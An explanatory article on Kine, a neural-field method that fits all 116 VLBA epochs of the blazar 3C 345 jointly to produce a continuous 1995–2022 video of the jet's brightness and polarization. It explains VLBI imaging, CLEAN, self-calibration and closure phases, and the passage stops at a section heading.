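# Kine, the AI method that turned 27 years of radio observations into a video of a black hole's jet

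## What was made, by whom and from which observations?

Kine is an imaging method that turns radio-telescope observations of a changing object, made on many separate dates, into a continuous video. Its developers used it to make a video of the jet of 3C 345, a distant galaxy whose central black hole drives a narrow stream of plasma almost straight towards Earth at nearly the speed of light. The video covers 1995 to 2022 and shows the brightness and polarization of the jet's radio emission at every point. Polarization describes how strongly the radio waves favor one direction of vibration, and which direction that is. The data come from observations on 116 dates, called epochs, by the Very Long Baseline Array (VLBA), a set of ten radio antennas across the United States.

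Marianna Foschi, Brandon Zhao, Antonio Fuentes, Katherine Bouman, José Luis Gómez and Aviad Levis published the method and the video in *Nature* on 26 August 2026, under the title "Video reconstruction of variable VLBI observations with neural fields". Foschi led the work together with Zhao, of Caltech, and Fuentes, of the Instituto de Astrofísica de Andalucía (IAA-CSIC), according to a statement the institute released the same day. The research forms the core of Foschi's doctoral thesis at the institute, which Gómez supervised, and Foschi is now a postdoctoral researcher at Caltech. Levis was a postdoctoral researcher in Bouman's group at Caltech and is now an assistant professor at the University of Toronto, according to Caltech's *AI and physics combine to reveal the 3D structure of a flare*. Several of the six had already worked on images of black holes with the Event Horizon Telescope,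 a worldwide network of radio observatories, according to Live Science's *See the highest-resolution footage of a black hole jet ever taken*. The team conceived Kine for that network.

The paper is two months older than *To astronomy and beyond*, a University of Toronto article on Levis's part in the work. The article is dated 23 October 2026, which is probably why some reports place the work in that month.

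Kine, which news coverage usually calls an AI system, is built around a neural network. Space Daily's *Astronomers had only 116 observations of the jet* (2026) explains that the team fits this network directly to the radio measurements, and that Kine is unrelated to programs that make video clips from a written prompt. IAA-CSIC reports a resolution about four times finer than before, and that the bright features in this jet do not behave like the shock waves astronomers had taken them for.

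### Jets and blazars

Most large galaxies have a supermassive black hole at the centre, with a mass between a million and ten billion Suns. Gas falling towards the hole forms a rotating disk, and the centre of the galaxy may then shine brightly enough for astronomers to call it an active galactic nucleus. Some of these nuclei also produce jets, a pair of narrow streams of plasma (gas whose electrons have separated from their atoms) that leave in opposite directions. Blandford, Meier and Readhead (2018), in *Relativistic Jets in Active Galactic Nuclei*, review jets on every scale from the size of the solar system to the distances between galaxies.

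The leading explanation for how a black hole launches a jet involves magnetic fields. *General Relativistic Modeling of Magnetized Jets from Accreting Black Holes* (2012) illustrates it with a simple model, in which a magnetic field line is fixed at its lower end to a sphere and at its upper end to a ceiling that represents the surrounding gas. When the sphere spins, it winds the line into a coil. The coiled part of the field, with strength B, exerts a pressure of roughly B²/8π, so the coil pushes against the ceiling like a compressed spring. As the sphere keeps spinning, it adds turns to the coil, which drives plasma outwards along the axis. A black hole has no surface to hold a field line, but a spinning one drags the space around it along, and this winds up the field in much the same way. In the Toronto article, Levis also describes the fields as coiled "like a spring".

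In 1977, Roger Blandford and Roman Znajek proposed a mechanism that powers jets with energy from the black hole's rotation. Its efficiency depends strongly on the hole's spin and the magnetic flux through it, as the review *AGN Accretion Discs* (2023) explains. Blandford and his co-authors conclude that jets form where the hole spins and the disk is strongly magnetized. Wanjek (2026), in *The Missing Link Between Black Holes and Their Powerful Jets*, is more guarded because theorists expect the necessary strong fields to survive most easily in a hot, thick inflow of gas, which leaves open how black holes that feed rapidly can launch jets.

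A blazar is an active nucleus with one of its jets directed towards Earth. Matter moving at nearly the speed of light concentrates its radiation forwards, so a jet's direction strongly affects how bright it looks. For example, Blandford and colleagues write that a jet with a Lorentz factor of 10 (about 99.5 per cent of the speed of light) can look some 60 million times brighter when it heads straight for the observer than an identical jet heading away. This is why radio images of blazars nearly always show a single jet, with a bright "core" at one end.

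### Where 3C 345 lies

3C 345 is in the constellation Hercules. Astronomers also class it as a quasar, an active nucleus that outshines its host galaxy, and its jet points towards us. Its redshift is 0.593, so the expansion of the universe has stretched its radiation to 1.593 times the original wavelength. Under standard cosmological assumptions, the radio waves travelled for about 5.7 billion years before reaching the VLBA.

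At such a distance, even a very long jet covers a tiny angle. Astronomers divide a degree into 3,600 arcseconds, an arcsecond into 1,000 milliarcseconds, and a milliarcsecond into 1,000 microarcseconds. One milliarcsecond is roughly the gap between a car's headlights seen from the Moon, according to MOJAVE's *Project Description*. Röder, Ros and colleagues (2024) calculate in *Up around the bend* that one milliarcsecond at the distance of 3C 345 corresponds to 6.65 parsecs, or about 22 light-years.

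That figure applies to lengths across the sky, but the jet of 3C 345 runs mostly along the line of sight, at an angle to it of 3 to 6.8 degrees according to Space Daily. At 6.8 degrees the jet would be more than eight times as long as it looks, and at 3 degrees about nineteen times, so one milliarcsecond of the video may cover about 180 to 410 light-years of jet. Röder and colleagues, working from observations at a higher radio frequency, favour the lower end of the range of angles, at most about 3.4 degrees.

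On the sky, the jet leaves the core towards the west and turns north-west about 4 or 5 milliarcseconds out. Bright patches, called knots or components, travel along it. Astronomers have long followed these knots, and *Three Decades of Very Long Baseline Interferometry Monitoring of the Parsec-Scale Jet* (Schinzel, Lobanov and Zensus, 2009) draws on observations that began in 1979.

### How ten antennas observe one jet

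The smallest angle that a telescope can resolve is roughly the wavelength divided by the telescope's width. The observations of 3C 345 use radio waves at 15 gigahertz, which have a wavelength of 2 centimetres. At this wavelength, a single 25-metre VLBA dish blurs together everything within nearly 3 arcminutes, so the whole visible jet would look like a single point. To see finer detail, astronomers combine the signals of antennas that stand far apart, a technique called very long baseline interferometry (VLBI). The VLBA's outermost stations, on Mauna Kea in Hawaii and Saint Croix in the Caribbean, are about 8,600 kilometres apart. Dividing the wavelength by this distance gives a resolution of about half a milliarcsecond.

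The price of this sharpness is that the array does not take a picture. Each antenna records the incoming radio waves, and a special-purpose computer afterwards compares the recordings pair by pair. Every pair yields a number called a visibility, which measures how strongly one particular pattern of stripes is present in the brightness of the sky. The distance and direction between the two antennas fix the spacing and tilt of the stripes. If I(x, y) is the brightness at position (x, y), the visibility is

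V(u, v) = ∫∫ I(x, y) e^(−2πi(ux + vy)) dx dy,

where u and v give the separation of the antennas, in wavelengths, as it would appear from the source. In mathematical terms this is one component of the image's Fourier transform. With every component in hand, an astronomer could compute the image exactly.

Ten antennas make only 45 pairs. As the Earth rotates, the separations between the antennas change as seen from the source, so each pair samples a series of stripe patterns during a session, but large gaps remain. Bouman, Johnson and colleagues (2017), in *Reconstructing Video from Interferometric Measurements of Time-Varying Sources*, call the set of measured components sparse. Many different images can fit the same sparse set, so every VLBI image depends partly on the method used to fill the gaps.

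To measure polarization, the antennas record the waves' left-handed and right-handed circular vibrations separately. Astronomers combine the two to compute Q and U, which express how far the waves favour one direction of vibration over the direction at right angles to it. The polarized intensity is P = √(Q² + U²), and P divided by the total intensity is the fractional polarization. The direction of vibration is ½ arctan(U/Q).

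A polarization map indirectly shows a jet's magnetic field, because the jet's radio emission comes from electrons spiraling around the field lines and normally vibrates at right angles to the field. In the video of 3C 345, the polarization pattern persists for almost three decades. Foschi considers it compatible with a toroidal field, whose lines run in rings around the jet, and thinks the rings could belong to a larger helix. A field wound up by rotation should look roughly like this. Röder and colleagues describe the field at 15 gigahertz as running lengthwise, which they attribute to a layer of shearing plasma. A helix has both a ring-like and a lengthwise part, so the two descriptions may differ less than they seem to.

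### The 116 epochs

The observations come from MOJAVE (Monitoring Of Jets in Active galactic nuclei with VLBA Experiments), a programme that has followed the jets of several hundred active galaxies. It publishes its calibrated visibilities for anyone to use.

MOJAVE began in 2002, seven years after the video starts. An earlier project, the VLBA 2 cm Survey, observed about a third of the same jets from 1994 to 2002, and the MOJAVE team has also processed suitable observations by other astronomers from the VLBA's archive. Lister, Aller and colleagues (2017) published a collection in *MOJAVE* in which 86 per cent of the observations came from the programme itself and the rest from the archive. The "MOJAVE data" on 3C 345 are thus a uniformly processed series with more than one origin.

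Each epoch combines several scans of a galaxy, taken during one observing session at different stages of the Earth's rotation. In one recent phase of the programme, the team observed 40 galaxies in each 24-hour session, an average of 36 minutes per galaxy. Lister and colleagues accepted an observation only if it had at least three well-separated scans and used at least eight of the ten antennas, including one in Hawaii or on Saint Croix. The jet of 3C 345 changes over months and years and hardly moves within a day, so astronomers can safely treat each epoch as a single moment.

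The 116 epochs over 27 years average about one every twelve weeks, though the intervals are irregular. Most of the 437 galaxies in Lister and colleagues' collection had far fewer, between 5 and 15 by the end of 2016, while the most frequently observed, BL Lacertae, had 128.

The quality of the data varies over time. Wider recording bandwidths cut the noise in MOJAVE's images to about a third between 2002 and 2016. The team also discovered that all VLBA measurements at 15 gigahertz after the spring of 2019 were between 10 and 20 per cent too faint. It used another telescope's measurements to correct the archive up to the observations of 3 January 2022. Without such a correction, the jet would seem to dim abruptly in the last few years of the video.

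Press coverage is imprecise about some of these facts. The observations span 27 years, from 1995 to 2022, but the Toronto article refers to "nearly 30 years" and the headline of IFLScience's *Incredible Video Of Black Hole Jet Took 30 Years Of Data* (2026) rounds this up to 30. The headline of *Un agujero negro parece estar expulsando plasma* (Parolari, 2026) describes the observations as 27 years of photographs, and Live Science refers to 116 images. The MOJAVE team does publish an image for each epoch, but it computes these images from the visibilities, and Kine uses the visibilities directly.

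Space Daily states that all 116 epochs in the video are MOJAVE observations at 15 gigahertz, and IAA-CSIC also mentions only MOJAVE. Live Science names both MOJAVE and BEAM-ME (Blazars Entering the Astrophysical Multi-Messenger Era) as VLBA programmes that observed the jet, but it doesn't claim that BEAM-ME data went into the video. Röder and colleagues took 87 epochs of 3C 345 from BEAM-ME and its predecessor, but those observations are at 43 gigahertz. *Relationship between the γ-ray variability and the pc-scale jet* (2025), which uses both programmes to study another blazar, confirms BEAM-ME's frequency. A jet's bright core appears at a slightly different place at each frequency, so a video that mixed the two would show the core shifting when nothing had moved.

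## Why can the observations not simply be joined into a film?

The MOJAVE team's images of the 116 epochs make a poor film when played in sequence. The array measured a different part of the image at each epoch, and astronomers had to fill in the rest. The resulting changes between images look much like movement in the jet.

### What the array measures

*High Resolution Radio Astronomy Using Very Long Baseline Interferometry* (Middelberg and Bach, 2008) compares the radio waves at two antennas to two corks on a windy lake. Corks that float close together bob almost in step, while corks several metres apart move independently. A visibility is a complex number, with an amplitude and a phase, that expresses how well the waves at two antennas match. For a single point of brightness S at position (x₀, y₀), the Fourier integral for V(u, v) reduces to S e^(−2πi(ux₀ + vy₀)). Every pair of antennas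 then measures the same amplitude, S, and the phase depends on where the point is. With two points, the contributions add up for some pairs and cancel for others. Astronomers infer the shape of the source from these differences.

The numbers u and v are coordinates on the Fourier plane, where each pair of antennas occupies one point at any moment. As the Earth turns, that point moves along part of an ellipse. Twelve hours of observing give all the coverage an array can provide at one frequency. After that, the points only reach positions opposite those already measured, and the visibility at (−u, −v) follows directly from the one at (u, v). MOJAVE observes each galaxy in a few short scans, so its 45 pairs trace rows of short arcs with wide gaps between them.

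Points far from the centre of the plane correspond to fine detail. The VLBA's longest baseline (the distance between two antennas) is 8,611 kilometres, according to NRAO's *Angular Resolution & u-v Coverage*, a guide from the US National Radio Astronomy Observatory. At a wavelength of 2 centimetres, the array's resolution of about half a milliarcsecond is more exactly

0.02 m ÷ 8,611,000 m ≈ 2.3 × 10⁻⁹ radians ≈ 0.48 milliarcseconds.

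Space Daily gives the nominal beam of the 3C 345 data, meaning the width of the blur in an image made from them, as 475 microarcseconds, practically the same. In most images the beam is an ellipse, because the array extends further east to west than north to south. Lister and colleagues give its typical size in MOJAVE's images as 1.1 by 0.5 milliarcseconds.

The plane also has a gap at its centre. The two closest antennas, at Pie Town and Los Alamos in New Mexico, are about 240 kilometres apart, which corresponds to stripes some 17 milliarcseconds wide. The array barely detects emission much smoother than this. This gap does little harm for MOJAVE's jets and matters less than the gaps further out. Lister and colleagues found that the VLBA typically misses no more than about 5 per cent of the radiation that a single large dish picks up from these jets.

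### How CLEAN chooses an image

If an astronomer takes an image that fits the data and adds a pattern made only of stripes that no pair of antennas measured, the new image predicts exactly the same visibilities. There are infinitely many such patterns, so infinitely many images can explain the data, as Bouman, Johnson, Zoran and colleagues (2015) write in *Computational Imaging for VLBI Image Reconstruction*. Choosing among them requires an assumption about what the sky looks like.

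The simplest way to compute an image is to set every unmeasured component to zero. Astronomers call the result the dirty image. In it, each point of the sky appears as a copy of the "dirty beam", a central peak surrounded by false spots called sidelobes. In an example from Middelberg and Bach, the sidelobes near the centre reach more than 25 per cent of the peak. A blazar's core is far brighter than its jet, so sidelobes this strong would hide most of the jet.

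CLEAN, which Högbom published in 1974, is the standard way to remove them. It assumes that the sky consists of separate points, and it works as follows:

1. Find the brightest pixel in the dirty image.
2. Centre a copy of the dirty beam on that pixel, scale it to the pixel's brightness and multiply it by a small fraction, the loop gain.
3. Subtract this copy from the image, and record the position and the amount as a component.
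4. Repeat with what is left, until the remaining sidelobes are well below the noise.
5. Replace every recorded point with a smooth blob the size of the dirty beam's central peak, and add the leftover image.

With a loop gain of 0.1, for example, each round removes a tenth of the peak, and an isolated point takes 22 rounds to fall below a tenth of its original brightness. Small steps limit the damage if a peak is partly the sidelobe of something else.

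Astronomers measure the improvement by dynamic range, the ratio of the brightest point in an image to the faintest feature they can tell from noise. In practice, they often divide the peak brightness by the typical fluctuation in an empty part of the image. In Middelberg and Bach's example, CLEAN raises this ratio from 25 to 144. MOJAVE's images reach a few thousand.

The person running CLEAN must decide where to place "windows", the areas in which it may look for peaks, and how much weight to give each measurement. A window that is too small leaves out real emission, while one that is too large can lead to sidelobes being treated as part of the jet. *Radio & Optical Interferometry* (2012) describes two basic options for weighting. Natural weighting counts each measurement equally and shows faint emission best, whereas uniform weighting counts each part of the Fourier plane equally, which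 sharpens the image but reduces sensitivity somewhat. *Identifying synergies between VLBI and STIX imaging* (2024) adds two more choices, the loop gain and the taper (a reduced weight for long baselines), and calls CLEAN a "strongly supervised algorithm" whose success depends on the astronomer's sense of what the source looks like.

Two careful astronomers can therefore obtain different images from the same data. Kim, Nikonov and colleagues (2024), in *Bayesian self-calibration and imaging in Very Long Baseline Interferometry*, object that these decisions act as a strong hidden assumption, and that CLEAN does not estimate the uncertainty in its image. *Multi-scale and Multi-directional VLBI Imaging with CLEAN* (2023) points out that the list of points fits the visibilities but does not look like a jet, and that blurring the points in the last step to make them look like one spoils the fit.

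Much of this criticism comes from people developing alternatives to CLEAN, and even they grant that it has served astronomers well, particularly when the calibration is poor. CLEAN is weakest on faint, spread-out emission, which a collection of points describes badly. A jet contains a good deal of this emission between its bright knots.

### Scrambled phases

The phases, which carry the information about position, arrive badly distorted. At higher radio frequencies the main cause is water vapour, which mixes poorly with air and delays the waves by an amount that changes as the wind blows it over an antenna. Middelberg and Bach estimate that astronomers can average a signal for about two minutes at 5 gigahertz before the atmosphere changes too much, but at 43 gigahertz the limit can be as short as 30 seconds.

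Fortunately, most of these errors belong to individual antennas rather than to pairs. If φ₁₂ is the true phase for antennas 1 and 2, and θ₁ and θ₂ are the errors at the two antennas, the measured phase (ignoring noise) is

φ₁₂ + θ₁ − θ₂.

Only differences between the errors matter, so one antenna can serve as the zero point. Ten antennas then have nine unknown errors but 45 measured phases.

Self-calibration uses this surplus. The astronomer starts with a rough model of the source, often a single point, and computes the antenna errors whose correction would bring the measured phases closest to the model's. After correcting the phases, the astronomer uses CLEAN to make a better image, which becomes the next model, and repeats these steps until the image stops changing. Astronomers usually correct the amplitudes in a similar way.

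A false feature in the model can survive this process. If CLEAN picks up a sidelobe in one round, self-calibration adjusts the data to agree with it, and the feature returns in the next image. Middelberg and Bach once watched a doctoral student produce a map of a colleague's name from a data set that contained only noise. They add that strong false features are hard to create this way, but weak structure is easily affected. *Deep Learning VLBI Image Reconstruction with Closure Invariants* (2024) warns that the process can produce markedly different images when the phases are very unstable, as they are for the Event Horizon Telescope. Imaging is easier with the VLBA at 15 gigahertz, where jets are usually bright and simple enough for the cycle to settle.

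Closure phases avoid the problem. Adding up the measured phases around a triangle of antennas gives

(φ₁₂ + θ₁ − θ₂) + (φ₂₃ + θ₂ − θ₃) + (φ₃₁ + θ₃ − θ₁) = φ₁₂ + φ₂₃ + φ₃₁,

because each antenna's error enters once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign. Ten antennas form 120 triangles, but many of the sums follow from others. The number of independent closure phases is (N − 1)(N − 2)/2, which is 36 for N = 10. This is the original 45 phases minus the nine unknown errors, so the price of immunity is a fifth of the phase information.

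MOJAVE's published visibilities have already been self-calibrated, so they partly reflect the models the team used. The closure phases are unaffected by those models, because a correction to a single antenna's phase cancels when the phases are summed around a triangle of antennas, just as an error does.

Neither technique can recover where the source is in the sky, because shifting the whole image changes the phases exactly as a particular set of antenna errors would. Each epoch's image therefore has an arbitrary position, and astronomers have to align the images afterwards, usually by assuming that the core doesn't move.

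### Why the sequence flickers

The 116 epochs differ widely in coverage and noise, so their images have different flaws, which a viewer cannot easily learn to ignore. The early survey observed each galaxy for about an hour per session. In 2006, the MOJAVE team cut the time at 15 gigahertz to about a third to make room for three other frequencies, according to *MOJAVE XIII. Parsec-Scale AGN Jet Kinematics Analysis* (2016). In 2007, it increased the number of galaxies per session from 18 to 25. The archival epochs followed different schedules.

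Antennas also drop out. Röder and colleagues report that a hurricane put the Saint Croix antenna out of action for a time between 2017 and 2018. Without it, the longest baseline is the 7,502 kilometres from Mauna Kea to Hancock, New Hampshire, and the resolution worsens from 0.48 to 0.55 milliarcseconds. Losing Mauna Kea instead would reduce the longest baseline to 5,767 kilometres and worsen the resolution to 0.72 milliarcseconds. An epoch with eight antennas has 28 pairs, compared with 45 for all ten.

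In six images of the galaxy 0012+610 taken between January 2017 and June 2019, the longer axis of the beam varied between 0.66 and 0.86 milliarcseconds, and its direction turned by almost 30 degrees. In a film, a knot close to the core could appear to merge with it in one frame and separate in the next because the beam had changed. Leftover sidelobes also fall in different places at each epoch, so faint patches appear and disappear.

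Lining up the images by the core introduces another false motion. A new knot is at first too close to the core for the array to separate the two, so the measured position of the core shifts towards the knot. Everything further along the jet then seems to move back towards the core.

Astronomers can reduce the flicker by blurring all the images to a common beam. Rastorgueva, Wiik and colleagues (2011) did this for six epochs of another blazar in *Multifrequency VLBA study of the blazar S5 0716+714 during the active state*. Blurring evens out the sharpness, but it removes detail from the best epochs, and the gaps in the Fourier plane still differ from one epoch to the next. Other methods, including Kine, reconstruct all epochs together.

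### Following a few blobs instead

For decades, most astronomers who measure motion in jets have done so without films. They describe the jet on each observing date with a few Gaussian components, which are round or oval blobs that fade smoothly outwards, and follow these from date to date. A round component takes four numbers (two for position, one for brightness and one for width), and an oval one takes six.

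The MOJAVE team fits the components to the visibilities rather than to the finished image, which makes better use of the array's resolution. In the method Lister and colleagues described in 2009, the core normally starts as an oval and the knots are round. After each fit, the astronomers look for emission not covered by the components and add another component wherever a patch of more than about 5 millijanskys (a unit of radio brightness) remains along the jet. They use the finished model as the starting point for the next epoch, adding or removing components as knots appear and fade.

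Next comes the question of which blob at one date is the same knot as which blob at another. The team checks whether position, brightness and brightness temperature (a measure of how concentrated the emission is) change consistently. Several members make the final decision, according to *A Probabilistic Method for Estimating VLBI Jet-Component Ejection Epochs* (2026). Only features that they can follow reliably over at least five epochs count as "robust". For each of these the team fits a path with constant speed, and for those with ten or more epochs also a path with constant acceleration, in which the east–west position is

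x(t) = μₓ(t − tₓ₀) + ½ μ̇ₓ(t − t_mid)².

Here μₓ is the average angular speed, μ̇ₓ is the acceleration, t_mid is the middle of the observing period, and tₓ₀ is when the knot would have left the core if it had always moved at its average speed. An equation of the same form gives the north–south position.

Fitting a path over many epochs is essential because single positions are too uncertain. Lister and colleagues tested this with ten pairs and one triplet of observations made within a week of each other, when the jets had hardly had time to change. About 68 per cent of the components had an east–west uncertainty below 0.08 milliarcseconds, but some positions differed by as much as 0.6. The knots in 3C 345 move 0.3 to 0.4 milliarcseconds a year, based on speeds reported by Space Daily and converted with Röder and colleagues' distance scale. Epochs are twelve weeks apart on average, so a knot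 moves about 0.08 milliarcseconds from one to the next, no more than a common measurement error. Over several years the real motion adds up and the errors largely average out.

Some of the scatter comes from uneven coverage. *Inner jet kinematics and the viewing angle towards the γ-ray narrow-line Seyfert* (2016) uses eight MOJAVE epochs of another galaxy. It attributes the points that stray from the fitted paths partly to small differences in coverage and partly to different regions of the same knot lighting up at different times.

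3C 345 was an early subject of this technique. In *Multiband polarimetric and total intensity imaging of 3C 345*, Ros, Zensus and Lobanov report three VLBA observations from 1995 and 1996. At 15 gigahertz, they described the inner 3 milliarcseconds of the jet with a core and two moving components, which they tentatively matched to knots C7 and C8. At 43 gigahertz, which gives a sharper view, Röder and colleagues needed a core, two stationary components and seven moving ones.

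Even with good data, matching components can be ambiguous. New knots in 3C 345 seem to pass through one of the stationary features and temporarily blend with it. Röder and colleagues cite a 2012 study that found knots speeding up after they emerged, and a 2022 study that found the same knots moving at constant speed. The blazar 0716+714 is a more extreme case. Two groups used archival observations that covered much of the same period, but one concluded that its knots moved outwards quickly and the other that its jet was stationary. Rastorgueva and colleagues suspect that CLEAN's difficulty with faint, diffuse emission contributed to the disagreement.

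Lister and colleagues caution that some components may be "mathematical constructs" that help reproduce a complicated distribution of brightness, rather than real objects. If the brightness shifts within a large, diffuse knot, the centre of the fitted component moves too, and the knot can seem to drift back towards the core even though nothing has travelled in that direction.

The technique also discards most of the jet. A core and seven round knots are described by just 34 numbers, which leave out the emission between the knots, any structure within them, and the speed of the plasma around them. When Röder and colleagues averaged many 43-gigahertz images of 3C 345, they found signs of how much is missing. The combined image showed a broad jet, while each single epoch showed only the parts that were lit at the time. They concluded that the jet looks bent in individual images because knots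 left the core in different directions, not because the jet itself bends.

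## How does Kine turn radio data into a continuous video?

Kine treats the 27-year video as a single function and fits it to all 116 epochs together. The function is a neural field, a neural network that takes a position on the sky and a date and returns the brightness and polarization there on that date. Because Kine doesn't start from a separate image for each date, it avoids the main source of flicker. It also covers the whole jet instead of a few knots.

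Space Daily outlines how the team fits the network. In order, the computer does the following:

1. It takes the date of an epoch and uses the network to calculate the brightness and polarization across the patch of sky that contains the jet.
2. It uses a forward model to predict what the antennas would have measured if the jet had really looked like that.
3. It works out how far these predictions are from the real measurements.
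4. It adjusts the network's weights (the numbers that determine its output) to make the mismatch smaller.
5. It repeats these steps, with the same network for all 116 epochs, until the mismatch stops shrinking.

The finished network can then produce a frame for any date between the first epoch and the last.

Space Daily's outline gives neither formulas nor the size of the network. *Dynamic Black-hole Emission Tomography with Physics-informed Neural Fields* (Feng, Chael and colleagues, 2026) and *NeuralDMD* (SaraerToosi, Tu and colleagues, 2025) explain more explicitly how such networks work. Levis is a co-author of both papers and Bouman of the first. The papers' methods differ from Kine in important ways, but they also fit neural fields to interferometer data. They are therefore a good guide to the general technique, though not to the particular settings the Kine team chose.

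### A video as one function

An ordinary video stores a brightness for every pixel in every frame. A modest video of the jet, with 200 by 200 pixels and one frame per epoch, would contain 4.64 million of these values, and nothing would connect a pixel in one frame to the same pixel in the next. A neural field replaces this long list with a formula,

I(x, y, t; w),

where I is the brightness, x and y are the position, t is the date, and w stands for all the weights. In Kine, x and y are right ascension and declination, the sky's equivalents of longitude and latitude.

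The network is a chain of layers. Each layer receives a list of numbers h and computes a new list

φ(Wh + b),

where W and b contain some of the weights and φ is a fixed curve, the same throughout the fit. In words, the layer forms many different weighted sums of its inputs and bends each result. The bending is essential. Without it, the whole chain would amount to one weighted sum, and the brightness could only rise or fall evenly across the sky. With enough layers and suitable weights, the network can represent practically any pattern of light, including a bright core with several knots moving away from it.

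The main network of SaraerToosi and colleagues has roughly half a million weights in eight layers that each produce 256 numbers. Space Daily describes Kine's network only as having multiple layers.

The network also has to produce the polarization. It could output the quantities Q and U directly, or it could output the fractional polarization and the direction of vibration, from which Q and U can be calculated. The second option makes it easy to rule out impossible results, such as a polarized intensity greater than the total intensity. Space Daily doesn't specify which option Kine uses.

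A neural field has no built-in pixels or frames because x, y and t can take any value. In *Neural Interferometry*, Wu, Liu and colleagues consider this an advantage for radio astronomy, where measurements rarely fall on a regular grid. The irregular dates of the 116 epochs aren't a problem either, because the computer evaluates the network at the date of each observation, so the team doesn't need to assign the observation to the nearest frame.

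Kine makes its neural field change over time by taking time as an input alongside position. Another approach is to describe the first frame with one network and use a second to describe how that scene deforms afterwards. The choice matters for 3C 345 because its core keeps producing new knots. A network that takes time as an input can return a higher brightness where there was nothing before, whereas a deformation can only rearrange what was already there.

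A popular alternative to neural fields builds a scene from many Gaussian blobs and adjusts them automatically. Feng and colleagues decided against it because the number of blobs has to be fixed in advance, which works poorly for a scene if bright spots appear and disappear.

### Predicting what the antennas would measure

The network describes the sky, but the VLBA measures visibilities. The forward model connects the two. For an epoch at time tₙ, the predicted visibility for a pair of antennas at the point (u, v) of the Fourier plane is

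V̂(u, v, tₙ; w) = ∫∫ I(x, y, tₙ; w) e^(−2πi(ux + vy)) dx dy.

This is the Fourier integral that relates any image to its visibilities, but here the image comes from the network. A computer replaces the integral with a sum over a fine grid of positions. It can also predict the polarization data by using Q or U in place of I.

Predicting visibilities from an image is much easier than reconstructing an image from visibilities. The image is complete, so the computer only has to calculate the visibilities that the array measured, without filling gaps in the Fourier plane.

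The forward model also accounts for differences between epochs. If an antenna dropped out of a session, the computer predicts fewer visibilities for that date, so the team doesn't have to blur the sharper epochs to match the worst one. A change in coverage still affects what can be learned about the jet from the data, but it no longer produces a differently shaped blur in the video.

Space Daily reports that the team fits the network to visibilities "and related observables", but doesn't name the latter. Closure phases, which aren't affected by errors at individual antennas, would be an obvious choice, and the forward model could easily compute them too. SaraerToosi and colleagues point out that any differentiable calculation can replace the Fourier transform in a fit like this, meaning any calculation where a small change in the image produces a small, predictable change in the result.

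A joint fit also has to account for the arbitrary position of each epoch's image. If one epoch places the core slightly further west than the next, a network that fits both will show the entire jet jumping. Astronomers can align the epochs beforehand or fit the shifts too. They can also use closure phases, which don't depend on the source's position. The jet then doesn't have to jump to match the data, and a network that changes smoothly with time will tend to keep it in place. Space Daily's outline doesn't cover this step.

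### Fitting all 116 epochs at once

The computer needs a single number that expresses how badly the current video fits the data. This number is called the loss. For a neural field fitted to visibilities, it usually has the form

L(w) = Σₙ Σₖ |Vₙₖ − V̂ₙₖ(w)|² / σₙₖ².

The index n runs over the epochs and k over the measurements in each epoch. Vₙₖ is a measured visibility, V̂ₙₖ(w) is its predicted value, and σₙₖ is the typical size of the noise in that measurement. Feng and colleagues multiply this sum by ½, which doesn't affect which weights are best.

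Dividing by the square of the noise means that a visibility with twice the noise counts a quarter as much. This matters for the MOJAVE data, which became much less noisy over the years. If the noise in individual visibilities fell to a third of its 2002 level by 2016, as it did in the images, each visibility from 2016 would count about nine times as much as one from 2002. The early epochs still matter because few other data constrain their part of the video.

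The noise level also determines how close a fit should be. SaraerToosi and colleagues divide the sum by the number of measurements and call the result χ² (chi-squared). A value near 1, which their fits typically reach, means the predictions differ from the data by about as much as expected from the noise. A much larger value means the video doesn't account for something real in the data. A value far below 1 is also a bad sign, because the network has begun to reproduce the noise.

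To reduce the loss, the computer calculates how it would change if each weight were slightly larger. It then moves every weight a small step in the direction that lowers the loss:

w → w − η ∂L/∂w.

The learning rate, η, sets the size of the step. The computer can calculate the slopes for all the weights in a single backward pass. It starts from the mismatch and works back through the forward model, then through the network layer by layer, so the forward model has to be differentiable. SaraerToosi and colleagues use a refined version of the rule with a learning rate of 0.0001, and need between ten thousand and a million rounds, depending on the experiment.

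All epochs share the same weights, so when the computer changes a weight to improve the fit for 2003, the frames for 2002 and 2004 change too. If that worsens the fit for those years, later steps correct the weight again. The process settles on weights that fit all the epochs reasonably well. IAA-CSIC therefore describes each frame of the video as drawing on observations from the whole period, not only those made around that date.

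For example, a hurricane put the Saint Croix antenna out of action, and CLEAN produces blurrier images for the dates without it. In a joint fit, observations from before and after the gap still supply the long baselines. If those observations show two separate knots, a network that changes smoothly with time will usually keep the knots separate during the gap, as long as this agrees with the data from the remaining antennas.

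After the fit, the weights no longer change. To make the video, the team evaluates the function on evenly spaced dates, whether or not the VLBA observed on them. They used simulated jets to investigate how far the frames between epochs can be trusted.

### How input encoding sets the level of detail

A network of this kind has trouble with fine detail if it receives x, y and t as plain numbers. Two points that are very close together have almost identical coordinates, so the network must amplify a tiny difference to give them different brightnesses. Most neural fields avoid this by first converting each coordinate into a set of waves. This is called positional encoding, and Feng and colleagues write it as

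γ(x) = [sin x, cos x, sin 2x, cos 2x, …, sin(2^(L−1)x), cos(2^(L−1)x)].

Each pair of waves oscillates twice as fast as the pair before it, and the number L determines how many pairs there are. Suppose the video covers a strip of sky 10 milliarcseconds wide and a period of 27 years, and the coordinates are scaled so that the slowest wave fits exactly once into each. The fastest waves then have these lengths:

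| L | Fastest wave across the sky | Fastest wave in time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 milliarcseconds | 27 years |
| 4 | 1.25 milliarcseconds | 3.4 years |
| 6 | 0.31 milliarcseconds | 10 months |
| 8 | 0.08 milliarcseconds | 11 weeks |

With L = 8, two points 0.04 milliarcseconds apart are at opposite phases of the fastest wave, so the network can easily distinguish them. With L = 4, the same two points have nearly the same values in every wave, so the network will tend to give them similar brightnesses.

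The layers can combine waves into patterns finer than any single wave, so the fastest wave isn't a strict limit. Feng and colleagues describe L as setting the bandwidth of an "interpolation kernel", roughly how far a measurement's influence extends. A small L in time links frames that are years apart. A large L lets neighbouring epochs differ freely, and the frames between them could then change almost arbitrarily without affecting the fit.

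Choosing L involves a trade-off in both space and time. If L is too small, the video smears out a knot or spreads a month-long flare over half a year. If L is too large, the network can reproduce the noise, which brings back some of the flicker that a joint fit should remove. SaraerToosi and colleagues use values from 0 to 10 for the positions, choosing smaller ones when the data are sparser.

Space Daily doesn't report whether Kine encodes its inputs this way, or how it balances detail in space against detail in time. The team has released its code and the observations, so other astronomers can inspect the settings and try different ones.

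### One moving spot and one pair of antennas

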